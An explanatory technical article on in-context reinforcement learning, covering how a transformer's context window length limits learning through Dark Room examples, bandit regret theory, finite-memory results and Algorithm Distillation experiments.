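# Context window length as a limit on in-context reinforcement learning

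## How an agent learns within its context window

An agent doing in-context reinforcement learning improves at a task through trial and error while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network, stay fixed. It improves by conditioning each action on a record of its past observations, actions and rewards. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, that record has to fit in the context window, which is the stretch of recent history the network can attend to when it chooses an action. When the record outgrows the window, the oldest part drops out, and the agent may lose what it learned from that part. How much this affects performance depends on what the agent uses the record for.

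### Reinforcement learning in a dark room

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to make sequences of decisions. In the common set-up, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an agent receives an observation from its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number. Each such cycle is a timestep. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it knows. The aim is to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards often count for less, with a reward k timesteps away multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At first the agent does not know which actions lead to high rewards, so it has to explore, which often means not taking the best action it has found so far.

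*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a small test called Dark Room, which shows the problem in a simple form. The agent starts at the centre of a room of 9 by 9 cells and observes only its own coordinates. One unmarked cell is the goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 at every other timestep. It can step left, right, up or down, or stay put. After 20 timesteps the room resets and the agent returns to the centre, but the goal stays in the same cell.

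Every cell is within eight steps of the centre, so an agent that knows the goal's coordinates can reach it with time to spare. After finding the goal, the agent can do this on its next attempt only if the goal's location is still in memory. An agent that has not found the goal can enter at most 20 new cells per attempt, so searching the 80 cells besides the centre may take four attempts even with perfect planning. The record is useful during this search too, because its zeros mark cells the agent doesn't need to check again.

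### Learning in the weights and learning from memory

In most deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing its weights. The agent acts for a while, an algorithm works out which small weight changes would have made the rewarded actions more likely, and the cycle repeats. This works, but slowly. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted in *RL²* that the best results on Atari video games at the time took tens of thousands of episodes per game, or nearly 40 days of nonstop play, whereas a human player had needed two hours.

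An agent can also learn without changing its weights. An ordinary policy gives a probability for each action a given the current observation o, written π(a | o). An in-context learner has a policy π(a | o, h), where h is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards. The function π stays fixed, but the agent's behaviour changes as h grows. Laskin and colleagues call a policy that depends on a long history an "algorithm". The term is fair because such a policy, like a learning algorithm, takes in experience and outputs the next action. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes a practical difference in computation. Choosing an action takes one forward pass through the network, while changing the weights usually takes a backward pass too, which can take a lot of memory and time.

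A network acquires this ability through earlier training that changes its weights, called "outer training" here. In Dark Room, outer training can put nearly everything into the weights: how a step changes the coordinates, that there is exactly one goal, and how to sweep a room without doubling back. The agent then only has to learn which of the 81 cells holds the goal, a little over six bits of information. Moeini and colleagues report a hypothesis that early in-context learners mostly worked in a similar way, by identifying which training task the new one resembled and then acting as if it were that task.

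Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, show how fast an agent can learn within its context. They trained a transformer on 5 by 5 grids with a hidden reward, then froze its weights and gave it new grids where the reward's position and every cell's appearance were unfamiliar. After a single encounter with the reward in its context, the transformer performed close to the maximum, even from starting cells at least six steps away. In over 60% of simulations it took a shortcut that did not appear in the history it was given, compared with 2% for a chance policy. Two conventional learners trained to convergence on the same histories did worse. A separate exploratory policy had collected these histories, so the experiment tested how well the transformer used a history, but not how well it explored.

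### RL²: a learning procedure inside a recurrent network

Exploration was part of the problem from the start. Duan and colleagues and a DeepMind group (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*) published much the same idea in November 2016. It is now usually called RL², for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning".

Both groups used a recurrent network. It keeps a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers, rather than storing its history, and updates that state from the new input at every timestep. In Duan and colleagues' version, outer training draws a task at random from a large collection, and the agent makes several attempts at it. At each timestep, the network receives the current state of the environment, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an attempt. When an attempt ends, the environment resets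 but the recurrent state carries over. The recurrent state returns to its starting value only when the task changes. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over all the attempts at a task.

The choice of objective matters most. When the objective is the reward from the whole series of attempts, outer training favours networks that search early and use what they find later. If it were the reward from a single attempt, a long search that helped only on the next attempt would count as a failure. Outer training produces a learning procedure that nobody wrote, encoded in the weights, with its working memory in the recurrent state.

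Wang and colleagues checked that reward drove this procedure. They used bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates, and froze the weights after training. When they removed only the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance. Duan and colleagues tested an agent in small mazes with a hidden target. Its average successful path fell from 52 steps on the first attempt to 39 on the second, although it occasionally forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

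The capacity of such a memory affects how much an agent could learn after training ends, compared with what training put into its weights. Tests run before release cover most of what a network will ever be able to do if it can later learn only what fits in a short record, but they cover only a starting point if it can keep improving over thousands of attempts. Language-model agents already improve by accumulating experience in context, but memory may not be what limits them. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave language models raw records of attempts with their rewards, and found that flipping, randomising or removing the rewards left the improvement almost unchanged. This is close to the opposite of the bandit result. They argue that the model's prior, meaning what it brought from training, limits success in this setting.

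### Episodes, lifetimes and horizons

An episode is one attempt at a task, from reset to end. A lifetime is the series of episodes on one task over which the agent's memory is not reset. In Dark Room, an episode is 20 timesteps, so a lifetime of four episodes is 80 timesteps.

Published papers use "episode" and "trial" inconsistently. Duan and colleagues call one attempt an episode and the whole series of attempts a trial. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), which introduced the Adaptive Agent, deliberately reverses the two terms to match the literature on human behaviour. In that paper, memory that persists across trials and resets between episodes therefore lasts for the whole series of attempts. Wang and colleagues also use "episode" for the whole run on one task. Readers need to account for these differences before comparing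 figures across the papers.

The training horizon is the longest lifetime or history used in outer training. Length generalisation is the ability to keep making good use of histories longer than that. An agent's memory can have room for more experience than the agent has learned to use. For example, the maze agent of Duan and colleagues had a training horizon of two episodes. When they ran it for five, its paths in the later episodes were slightly longer than in the second, so it kept most of its gain but did not improve further.

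### Attention and its cost

A transformer keeps a record of the past instead of compressing it into a fixed number of values, as a recurrent state must. It consults this record at each step through an operation called attention, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) made the basis of the whole architecture.

The input to a transformer is a sequence of tokens, each represented as a list of numbers, or vector. Learned matrices turn every token's vector into three others: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token in the window, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, and a function called softmax converts them into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of the values under those weights. For all tokens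 at once this reads

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. An agent's network also masks out later tokens, so that each position draws only on its past.

In a simplified picture of attention in Dark Room, the agent starts an episode at the centre, and its query matches the key of an earlier timestep with a reward of 1. That timestep gets a large weight, so its value carries the goal's coordinates into the computation of the next action. Real networks spread this work over several layers and may be less tidy, but the distance back to the rewarded timestep still makes no difference, as long as that timestep is in the window.

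The number of timesteps that fit in a context window depends on the encoding. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) uses three tokens per timestep, one each for observation, action and reward, so a Dark Room episode takes 60 tokens. Other papers encode each timestep as one token, so the same episode takes 20.

Attention takes a lot of computation over long histories because it scores every token against every other, which gives n² scores for a window of n tokens. At three tokens per timestep, one Dark Room episode gives 3,600 scores and four episodes give 57,600, which is sixteen times as many for four times the history. Masking the future saves about half of these but doesn't change how fast they grow. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) reports that computing the scores takes on the order of n²d operations,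 where d is the size of the vectors, and that the weighted sum of values takes as many again. Only the computation of queries, keys and values grows linearly with n. The quadratic growth matters little for short histories. Vaswani and colleagues point out that an attention layer takes less computation than a recurrent one as long as n is smaller than d, which was 512 in their base model. Four episodes of Dark Room are well below that limit, but six attempts at the Adaptive Agent's longest tasks, at 300 timesteps each, exceed it.

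*Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory* (2021) gives a way to compute exactly the same result without storing all the scores at once, but the computing time still grows with the square of n. If an agent stores its old keys and values, the time to process each new query grows only in proportion to the length of its history, but the total over a lifetime is still quadratic. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that no algorithm for exact attention can do fundamentally better than quadratic time if the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely used but unproved conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, is true. Laskin and colleagues cite this quadratic growth as their reason for training on stretches of a learning history instead of the whole of it.

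### What a sliding window discards

When an agent's history outgrows the context window, the usual response is to slide the window, dropping the oldest timestep as each new one is added. As Murphy says of policies that see only the last k observations, such an agent cannot capture long-range dependencies.

In Dark Room, a short context window would hurt the search for the goal more than the return to a goal already found. Suppose the window holds 20 timesteps, the length of one episode. An agent that has found the goal and heads straight back in each new episode never goes more than 20 timesteps between rewards, so the window always contains a record of where the goal is. An agent still searching at the start of its fourth episode can see the cells it ruled out in the third, but not those it ruled out in the first two, so it may search the same part of the room again. With a window of 10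 timesteps, the agent can also lose its record of the goal. If it reaches the goal at the sixth timestep of an episode and then wanders off, the window no longer includes that discovery when the next episode begins. These examples assume an agent that makes perfect use of whatever it sees, and a trained network may well need a longer window.

Ma and colleagues built a gap of this kind into a bandit problem. The agent gets 50 pulls on a set of slot machines, then a series of distracting timesteps with random actions and no reward, then 50 more pulls on the same machines. With a gap of 50 timesteps, a transformer whose window was too short to span the gap had to explore the machines again, while one with a window longer than the whole training sequence could still use its earlier results.

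An agent's memory can reach further back than its context window. Some transformers cache the intermediate activations they compute for each token and reuse them later. The cached activations of a token still in the window may contain information from tokens that have since left it, because those earlier tokens were in the window when the network computed the activations. Each additional layer can extend this reach. Effective memory length is the number of past timesteps that can influence an action, either directly or through cached activations. The Adaptive Agent's transformer has this extended reach, but a transformer that recomputes everything from the truncated record has no access to timesteps that have left the window.

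## Theory of learning from a limited history

### Counting the episodes in view

The number of past attempts that an agent can attend to directly depends on three quantities:

episodes in view = window in tokens / (tokens per timestep × timesteps per episode).

With three tokens per timestep, a window of 3,000 tokens holds 50 Dark Room episodes. Ma and colleagues also tested agents on Dark Key-to-Door, where the agent has 50 timesteps to find a hidden key and then a hidden goal, and on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with 100 timesteps per episode. The same window holds 20 episodes of Dark Key-to-Door or 10 of Meta-World. Encoding each timestep as a single token would triple all three figures. Ma and colleagues found similar returns with both encodings on Dark Key-to-Door.

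The number of episodes in the context matters most when it is small. Moeini and colleagues cite a proof that, without strong assumptions, an imitator with a single trajectory in its context cannot do better than the policies that generated its training data. Beyond a single trajectory, the number of episodes an agent needs depends on what it has to work out from them.

### An imitator that sees part of the history

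Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer to learn in context by imitating an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, called the source algorithm. The source algorithm runs on many tasks, and the full record of each run, from first attempts to mastery, is a learning history. The transformer learns to predict the source algorithm's next action from the history up to that point. Ma and colleagues derive what a perfectly trained imitator would do.

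Let ρ(M) be the share of task M among the training tasks, x the history so far, including the current observation, and P(x | M) the probability that the source algorithm produces x on task M. Outer training minimises the average of −log π(a | x) over the saved histories. That average is smallest when π(a | x) equals P(a | x), the frequency with which the source algorithm takes action a after history x, over all tasks together. Bayes' rule splits this frequency by task:

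π(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) P(a | x, M),

where P(M | x) = ρ(M) P(x | M) / Σ_M′ ρ(M′) P(x | M′).

Ma and colleagues interpret this as posterior sampling. The imitator infers how probable each task is given the history, then acts as the source algorithm would on the likely tasks. They argue that a sliding window makes this inference worse by removing part of the evidence.

With the whole history, though, inferring the task makes no difference to the action. The source algorithm isn't given the task either and chooses its action from x alone, so P(a | x, M) is the same for every M and the sum reduces to P(a | x). An ideal imitator with the whole history therefore only has to carry out the source algorithm's procedure.

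This changes when the imitator receives only the last c timesteps, written x_c. The best prediction is now Σ_M P(M | x_c) P(a | x_c, M), and the second factor does differ between tasks, because the source algorithm chose its actions using earlier, task-dependent experience that is missing from x_c. The imitator has to average over every past that could have led to these timesteps. It also has to infer how far the source algorithm had progressed, because the same few timesteps could come from early exploration or late mastery.

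The actions in the window help with both guesses. Suppose two identical-looking slot machines, or arms, pay out on 50% and 60% of pulls, and that late in a run the source algorithm pulls the better arm 95% of the time. If the odds start even, one late pull of arm B moves them to 19 to 1 that B is the better arm. A single payout or failure changes the odds by a factor of at most 1.25, so it would take 14 failures in a row on arm A to move them as far. More pulls of B add little, because an algorithm that has settled on an arm keeps pulling it.

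Recent actions can therefore reflect evidence that has already left the window, which is one possible reason that improvement continues beyond the window's length. But at test time the actions in the window are the imitator's own, not those of an algorithm that saw the full history. If the imitator drifts towards the worse arm by chance, its own pulls look like a settled choice, and it may keep pulling that arm.

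### Two arms and a window of 200 pulls

Reliably ranking the same two arms can take hundreds of pulls. After n pulls of each, the difference between the observed success rates has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of √((0.25 + 0.24)/n), or 0.7/√n. The chance of ranking the arms wrongly falls to 5% when this mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. Solving for n gives (1.645 × 0.7/0.1)², or about 133 pulls per arm and 266 altogether.

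A window of 200 pulls cannot hold that many. If it contains 100 pulls of each arm, the chance of a wrong ranking is about 8%. But an agent that succeeds in maximizing reward pulls the better arm more often, which leaves fewer pulls of the worse arm in the window and makes the ranking less reliable. The chance of a wrong ranking rises to about 20% with 180 pulls of the better arm and 20 of the worse, and to about 27% with 190 and 10.

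Because the success rates are fixed, the order of the pulls carries no information about them, and four running counters, for pulls and payouts on each arm, preserve all the relevant evidence. Over a lifetime of 10,000 pulls, each counter needs at most 14 bits, so all four need at most 56. The raw record takes two bits per pull, one for the arm and one for the outcome, so the 200-pull window takes 400 bits. The window is about seven times as large as the counters and contains only the latest 2% of the evidence.

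### Why a fixed window means endless exploration

Theorists measure such mistakes by regret, the expected reward from always pulling the best arm minus the expected reward the agent collects. Here every pull of the worse arm adds 0.1 to the regret. A good learner's regret grows more and more slowly, but the regret of an agent with a fixed window grows in proportion to time, however good its rule for choosing arms is.

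For any fixed rule that chooses the next arm from the last c pulls alone, expected regret keeps growing at a constant rate in at least one version of the task. If the rule always stays on arm A after c pulls of A in a row, it will sometimes get stuck there when A is the worse arm, adding 0.1 to expected regret with every further pull. If some sequence of outcomes from those c pulls makes it switch to B, that sequence will keep recurring even when A is the better arm, and the agent will pull B each time. If the rule never pulls the same arm c times in a row, it pulls the worse arm at least once in every c timesteps.

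A longer window lowers the rate at which an agent must pull the worse arm. To keep the chance of a wrong ranking at 5%, an agent with a 2,000-pull window must always have about 70 pulls of the worse arm in its window, which means about 350 such pulls in every 10,000. An agent with a full record could make about 70 such pulls once and keep the results.

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses a sliding-window version of the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule. A UCB rule adds a margin to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. The margin shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more. The sliding-window version computes the average and the margin from only the last τ pulls. As old pulls of a neglected arm leave the window, the arm's count in the window falls and its margin widens until the rule tries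 it again.

They prove that for independent, bounded rewards the expected number of pulls of a bad arm is at most

C · T log(τ)/τ + τΥ + log²(τ),

where T is the total number of pulls, Υ is the number of times the reward rates change, and C grows roughly as one over the square of the gap between the arms. With no changes and a fixed τ, this bound grows linearly with T. An upper bound cannot show that the regret really is linear, but it agrees with the argument above. It is also loose for close arms. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and a window of 200, the leading term exceeds five times T, so it guarantees nothing. When the rates never change, Garivier and Moulines note, the best window is the entire history. The rule then becomes ordinary UCB, whose bad pulls grow only as log T.

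The sliding window was designed for tasks that change, where old evidence can mislead. If the number of changes Υ over T pulls is known in advance, a window of about √(T log(T)/Υ) pulls keeps the number of bad pulls to the order of √(ΥT log T). No rule can guarantee regret below the order of √T when changes are possible. In one simulation of 10,000 pulls, an arm's success rate jumped from 0.4 to 0.9 at pull 3,000 and fell back at pull 5,000. Ordinary UCB took a very long time to return to the arm that was best after the fall, while the sliding-window rule concentrated on it quickly. With a window of length τ, the agent must store the last τ actions and rewards to know which ones to drop. A related rule that gradually discounts old rewards did almost as well and needs only running totals.

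Regret also depends on how the agent uses its window. *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) considers a learner with a lifetime of T rounds that sees the losses of two options over the last T/10 rounds, with an adversary choosing the losses. A standard rule applied to the whole window can have regret proportional to T, whatever its learning rate. Restarting the same rule from scratch every T/10 rounds keeps regret on the order of √T, even though it ignores part of the available record. Regret can stay below linear here because the window grows with T. With a fixed window of c rounds, there would be T/c restarts, each adding about √c regret, so total regret would again be proportional to T.

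### Finite memory, with and without a clock

In 1956 Herbert Robbins considered a player who repeatedly chooses between two coins and may base each choice only on the last k tosses, which amounts to a context window of k timesteps. Smith and Pyke (1965), in *The Robbins-Isbell Two-Armed-Bandit Problem with Finite Memory*, found rules that were uniformly better than Robbins's. They conjectured that one rule in a larger class was the best possible, but by 1970 nobody had established an optimal rule.

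Cover and Hellman (1970), in *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, solved a more general version. Their agent has a memory with m possible states. After each pull it updates the state using the arm and the outcome, then picks the next arm from the state alone, and both rules stay the same for ever. A window of k coin tosses is a special case with 4ᵏ states. Cover and Hellman assume that the agent's designer knows the two reward distributions but not which arm has which, and that the agent can use random numbers. If both arrangements are equally likely, the largest long-run share of pulls on the better arm is

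r* = lᵐ⁻¹ / (lᵐ⁻¹ + 1),

where l is the largest factor by which a single outcome can change the odds between the two arrangements.

The share is below 1 for every finite m, so regret is linear. The size of the gap depends heavily on the problem. For rates of 0.5 and 0.6, l is 1.25. Two states then allow a share of 56%, eight allow 83%, and 32, which take five bits to store, allow 99.9%. In Cover and Hellman's example of coins with rates of 0.5 and 0.501, even 500 states allow only about 73%.

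Their proof considers, for each state, the ratio between how often the machine occupies it under the two arrangements. When the states are sorted by this ratio, it grows by a factor of at most l² from one state to the next, which limits how well m states can separate the two arrangements. *Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) developed the companion theory for deciding between two hypotheses from a stream of independent data. An agent's data are rarely independent, and *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) extended the theory to data whose distribution an adversary picks at each step, with bounds that are tight to within one state.

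*Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (2020) recounts a result of Hellman and Cover on how much randomness can help a machine with limited memory. For any memory size, there are problems on which every deterministic machine does hardly better than guessing, while a randomised machine of the same size is almost always right.

The formula for r* gives a limiting share but not how long the agent takes to approach it, which can be very long. For example, an agent with a window of 13 pulls might repeat its last arm unless the window shows 13 failures in a row on it. Its current arm is then its only record of anything older than the window. It leaves the worse arm after about 16,000 pulls on average and the better one after about 248,000, so in the long run it spends about 94% of its pulls on the better arm. After only 10,000 pulls, however, it would probably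 still be on the arm it started with.

The result is different for rules that may also depend on the time. Cover and Hellman report that Cover solved this version of Robbins's problem in 1968. Remembering the last two tosses is then enough for the share of pulls on the better coin to approach 1, even when both success rates are unknown.

An agent with a clock can find the better of two arms using two bits of memory, as a sketch for reward rates of 0.5 and 0.6 shows. One bit records the agent's favourite arm, and the other records whether every pull in the current test has been rewarded so far. The agent normally pulls the favourite. At scheduled times it pulls the other arm k times in a row and makes it the favourite if every pull is rewarded. The better arm passes this test with probability 0.6ᵏ and the worse one with probability 0.5ᵏ. If k grows as a suitable multiple of the logarithm of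 the number of tests, the sum of 0.5ᵏ over all tests is finite while the sum of 0.6ᵏ is infinite. The agent therefore abandons the better arm only a finite number of times and always returns to it. If the tests also get further apart, the average reward lost to testing per pull shrinks to zero. The clock determines when to test and the value of k, so the agent doesn't have to count.

The proof for machines without a clock does not carry over to machines with one. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), a survey, explains that such proofs rely on the machine settling into a steady long-run pattern, and a machine whose rule changes with time may not settle. A clock is a form of memory, as *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* points out, and it needs unlimited space over an unlimited lifetime. A real agent needs little memory for a clock, since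 counting to 10,000 takes 14 bits. A sliding window alone does not supply a clock, but an observation that includes the episode number would.

### Many arms and a few words of memory

Ordinary UCB stores a record for each of K arms, so its memory use grows with K. *Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits in Constant Space* (Liau, Price and colleagues, 2017) gives an algorithm that needs only a constant number of memory words, regardless of K. It makes repeated passes over the arms, halving its margin of error each time, and keeps only the best and second-best arm from the current and previous passes. It drops an arm for the rest of a pass as soon as that arm looks clearly worse than the previous pass's best.

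If Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the best arm, and Δ is the smallest such gap, the regret is of the order of

Σᵢ (1/Δᵢ) log(Δᵢ/Δ) log T.

Ordinary UCB achieves the same expression without the middle factor. Liau and colleagues' algorithm also re-explores, because it discards most of the results of earlier passes, but the number of passes depends on the gaps and not on the length of the lifetime. The result assumes that each arm's reward distribution never changes. It is compatible with Cover and Hellman's theorem because each memory word has on the order of log(KT) bits, so the memory grows slowly with the lifetime.

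Memory helps more when the rewards can vary. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) studies a learner that chooses among n options over T rounds in a changing environment. If an adversary fixes the rewards in advance, a learner with memory S can achieve regret of about √(nT/S), so quadrupling the memory halves the regret. This is nearly the best possible. If the adversary reacts to the learner, the learner needs memory of order √n to keep its regret sublinear in T.

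How often the agent can revise its memory also matters. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that acts in batches, cannot react to feedback within a batch, and carries only W bits from one batch to the next. About log T bits are enough for near-optimal regret, on the order of √(KT), if the learner gets feedback after every pull, and about log log T batches are enough if its memory is unlimited. A learner under both limits needs at least on the order of K/W batches to achieve this regret, because it must acquire an amount of information proportional to K about which arms are good and can carry only W bits between batches. An agent that compresses its record whenever the window fills has a similar bottleneck, but it can react to feedback between compressions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

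### When a short summary is enough

The four counters in the two-armed example are a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that gives the same predictions of future observations and rewards as the full history, whatever actions the agent takes next. The agent therefore loses nothing by using only the summary to choose its next action. If a small sufficient statistic exists, a short window limits only agents that store raw timesteps.

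In Dark Room, the agent can replace its full history with 81 bits, one per cell, that record whether the goal could still be there. These bits are always enough, whereas the raw record would be 60,000 tokens long after 1,000 episodes. Dark Key-to-Door has 6,561 possible tasks, one for each pair of key and goal cells, but 163 bits cover them all, with 81 for where the key could be, 81 for where the goal could be, and one for whether the agent is holding the key.

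Small tabular problems, in which the agent directly observes which of a limited number of states it is in, work in a similar way. The agent can count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and record the rewards. With nine states and four actions, this takes 324 transition counters, however long the lifetime. With 1,000 states and four actions, it takes four million. In a lifetime of 100,000 timesteps, nearly all of these would stay at zero, and a list of only the nonzero counters could be almost as long as the history.

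In some problems, no exact summary can be much smaller than the history. Suppose an agent passes through 1,000 rooms and may later have to return to any of them. In each room it sees the correct position of a switch, which was chosen by a coin toss. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of positions, and any two of them require different behaviour in at least one room, so the agent must remember 1,000 bits to always act correctly. If it visits one room per timestep, it must remember one bit per timestep. A bandit with more arms than pulls is similar, because a table with one result per arm lists the history in a different order.

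An agent can still do well without a sufficient statistic. The constant-space algorithm of Liau and colleagues discards nearly everything it learns about poor arms, so it has to repeat a modest amount of exploration. What an imitator needs to retain also depends on the algorithm it imitates. It needs counts and averages to imitate UCB, but to imitate an algorithm that trains a neural network, it may need to reproduce the effect of thousands of small weight changes, even if a very short summary of the history is enough for the task itself.

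### Policy improvement in a transformer block

Even when a short summary exists, a transformer may not be able to learn to maintain it. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) proves that a single block of linear attention, which omits the softmax, can carry out an update of SARSA, a classical reinforcement learning algorithm.

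SARSA estimates the return of an action in a given state as w·φ, where φ is a list of features of the state and action and w is a list of adjustable numbers. After n timesteps it changes w to

w′ = w + (α/n) Σᵢ [rᵢ₊₁ + γ w·φᵢ₊₁ − w·φᵢ] φᵢ,

where α is a step size. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a better one based on the reward that followed. Liang and Lai put the n timesteps into the prompt as columns, add one more column that contains w, and give explicit attention matrices for which the block outputs exactly w′. The agent uses w′ to choose its next n actions, and the cycle repeats. The transformer's own weights never change. A similar construction covers actor-critic methods, which adjust a policy and a value estimate together.

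The paper also proves that outer training can find these matrices, under fairly restrictive conditions. The transformer must learn by imitating the correct updates, its weights must start close to a solution, and the training tasks must be varied enough. The proof also treats training as a smooth flow instead of a series of noisy steps. In experiments, training reached the predicted structure even when the weights started at small random values. With non-linear attention, a version with two heads (parallel attention operations) and ReLU in place of softmax matched the correct updates, but single-head ReLU and softmax versions did not.

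The theorem holds for a history of any length n, and the main experiments set n to only 20. Information from more than 20 timesteps ago reaches the transformer only through w, which had 36 numbers in the SARSA experiments. w acts as a recurrent state, although it is stored in the prompt. Different histories can produce the same w, so it isn't a sufficient statistic, but it is enough for the policy to keep improving. The result therefore does not show how well a transformer could learn the same thing from a long raw history without a column for w.

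### Four limits with similar learning curves

When an agent's return rises over several episodes and then levels off below the best possible score, the cause may be the context window, but it may also be the training horizon, the quality of the learned procedure or the range of training tasks. Testing each possible cause requires a different experiment.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of window length by varying it while holding the training histories, the outer training and the test lifetime fixed. Ma and colleagues made such a comparison using a bandit task with a gap in the middle, and only the transformer with the short window had to explore again.

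A test of the training horizon uses lifetimes longer than any in outer training and a window long enough to cover them. Ma and colleagues trained with gaps of 50 timesteps and tested with gaps of 100 and 200. The long-window transformer performed much worse at the longer gaps, although the source algorithm's method works equally well after long and short gaps. The transformer's window was longer than the 150-timestep training sequences, but the longest test ran for 300 timesteps. The result isolates the effect of the training horizon only if the window covered all 300.

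The most informative way to test the quality of the learned procedure is to give the trained network the same memory as the algorithm it imitates. Liang and Lai ran their transformer, the exact SARSA and actor-critic updates, and an optimal policy on 100 unfamiliar tasks. The transformer closely followed the exact updates, so it lost little performance by imitating them. Both performed somewhat worse than the optimal policy. Liang and Lai attribute this gap to the linear value estimate, so a larger window would not have closed it.

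Isolating the effect of the range of training tasks requires an experiment that varies only the training tasks, or one that tests a single frozen agent on familiar and unfamiliar tasks over lifetimes of equal length. Liang and Lai moved their trained SARSA transformer from random nine-state problems to a grid with a cliff, where it matched the exact algorithm to two decimal places and found the shortest safe path. Moeini and colleagues describe a harder test from the original work on Algorithm Distillation. The test bandits' rewards were arranged so that the best policies from training would do badly, yet the agent's regret was nearly as low as that of standard bandit algorithms. An agent that had only learned to recognise its training tasks would have failed this test regardless of the length of its context window.

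## Experiments that vary the window in Algorithm Distillation

Before Algorithm Distillation, several research groups had trained transformers to imitate recorded play. The resulting agents could copy a policy but did not improve it by trial and error. Laskin and colleagues suspected two reasons. Some recordings came from experts that had finished learning, so they contained no improvement to imitate. Others contained learning, but the context window was too short to capture it. The Decision Transformer, for example, played Atari games that lasted hundreds or thousands of timesteps with only 10 to 17 timesteps in its context window. Laskin and colleagues therefore trained transformers on learning histories with windows that spanned several episodes, and varied the window's length to find out how much history the method needs.

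### From learning histories to a working agent

Outer training starts from the saved learning histories and repeats one step many times. It picks a random history, cuts a stretch of c consecutive timesteps from a random place in it, and has the transformer predict each action in the stretch from what came before. The stretch is long enough to cross from one episode into the next. The weights θ change so as to minimise

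L(θ) = −Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t),

where n runs over the learning histories and t over their timesteps, a_t is the action that the source algorithm took, o_t is the observation it had just received, and h_{t−1} is the history before that. Because of the cutting, h_{t−1} reaches back only to the start of the stretch. Rewards are part of the history, but nothing in the loss asks for a high return.

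At test time, the agent starts an unfamiliar task with an empty queue as its context window. It fills the queue with its own experience, without any demonstration, and the queue keeps only the last c timesteps.

Besides the bandit task, Laskin and colleagues used the 20-timestep Dark Room and a harder version with 17 by 17 cells and only one reward per episode. In their Dark Key-to-Door, episodes last 50 timesteps and the agent starts each one in a random cell. Watermaze is a three-dimensional maze, also with 50 timesteps per episode. The agent receives only a first-person image and has to find a hidden platform, which can be anywhere in a continuous space. The source algorithm for the grid rooms was A3C, which trains one network on the experience of many copies of the agent acting in parallel. Laskin and colleagues used 100 copies. For Watermaze they used a version of DQN with 16 copies.

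The test lifetimes were 1,000 episodes in the grid rooms and 160 in Watermaze. Returns rose in every environment. In the grid rooms they reached the level of an RL² agent trained for a billion timesteps, and in Watermaze they came within 13% of it.

### First signs at one episode, near-optimal play at two to four

Laskin and colleagues trained several transformers with different window lengths. The first signs of improvement appeared when the window was about as long as an episode. The transformers needed a window of two to four episodes to learn to play almost optimally.

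The environment for this experiment is Dark Room in the paper's text but Dark Key-to-Door in the figure's caption. Two to four episodes are 40 to 80 timesteps if the environment was Dark Room, and 100 to 200 if it was Dark Key-to-Door. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, cite the result as 200 timesteps, which fits the caption.

Laskin and colleagues explain the threshold at one episode by noting that the window still contains most of the previous episode when a new one begins. This helps only until the record of the goal drops out of the window during the new episode.

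A simple model may explain why a few more episodes make such a difference. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in 90% of episodes when the goal's location is in its window, and each success adds a new record of the location to the window. The agent loses the location only if it fails in as many consecutive episodes as the window holds. After any given success, the chance of this is about 10% with a one-episode window, 1% with two episodes and 0.01% with four, so in this model most of the benefit comes from the first few episodes.

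The experiment changed more than the window, however. Each transformer trained on stretches as long as its own window, so a longer window also meant a longer training horizon. The amount of outer training can affect such a comparison too. In the bandit task with a gap, Ma and colleagues tracked a transformer with a 50-timestep window and another with a 300-timestep window during outer training. The short-window transformer was ahead until somewhere between 25,000 and 30,000 updates, and then levelled off at a worse score while the other kept improving. Anyone who had stopped at 20,000 updates would have concluded that the shorter window was better. (The 300-timestep window was also just long enough for their longest test, so its poor results with long gaps point to the training horizon and not to missing history.)

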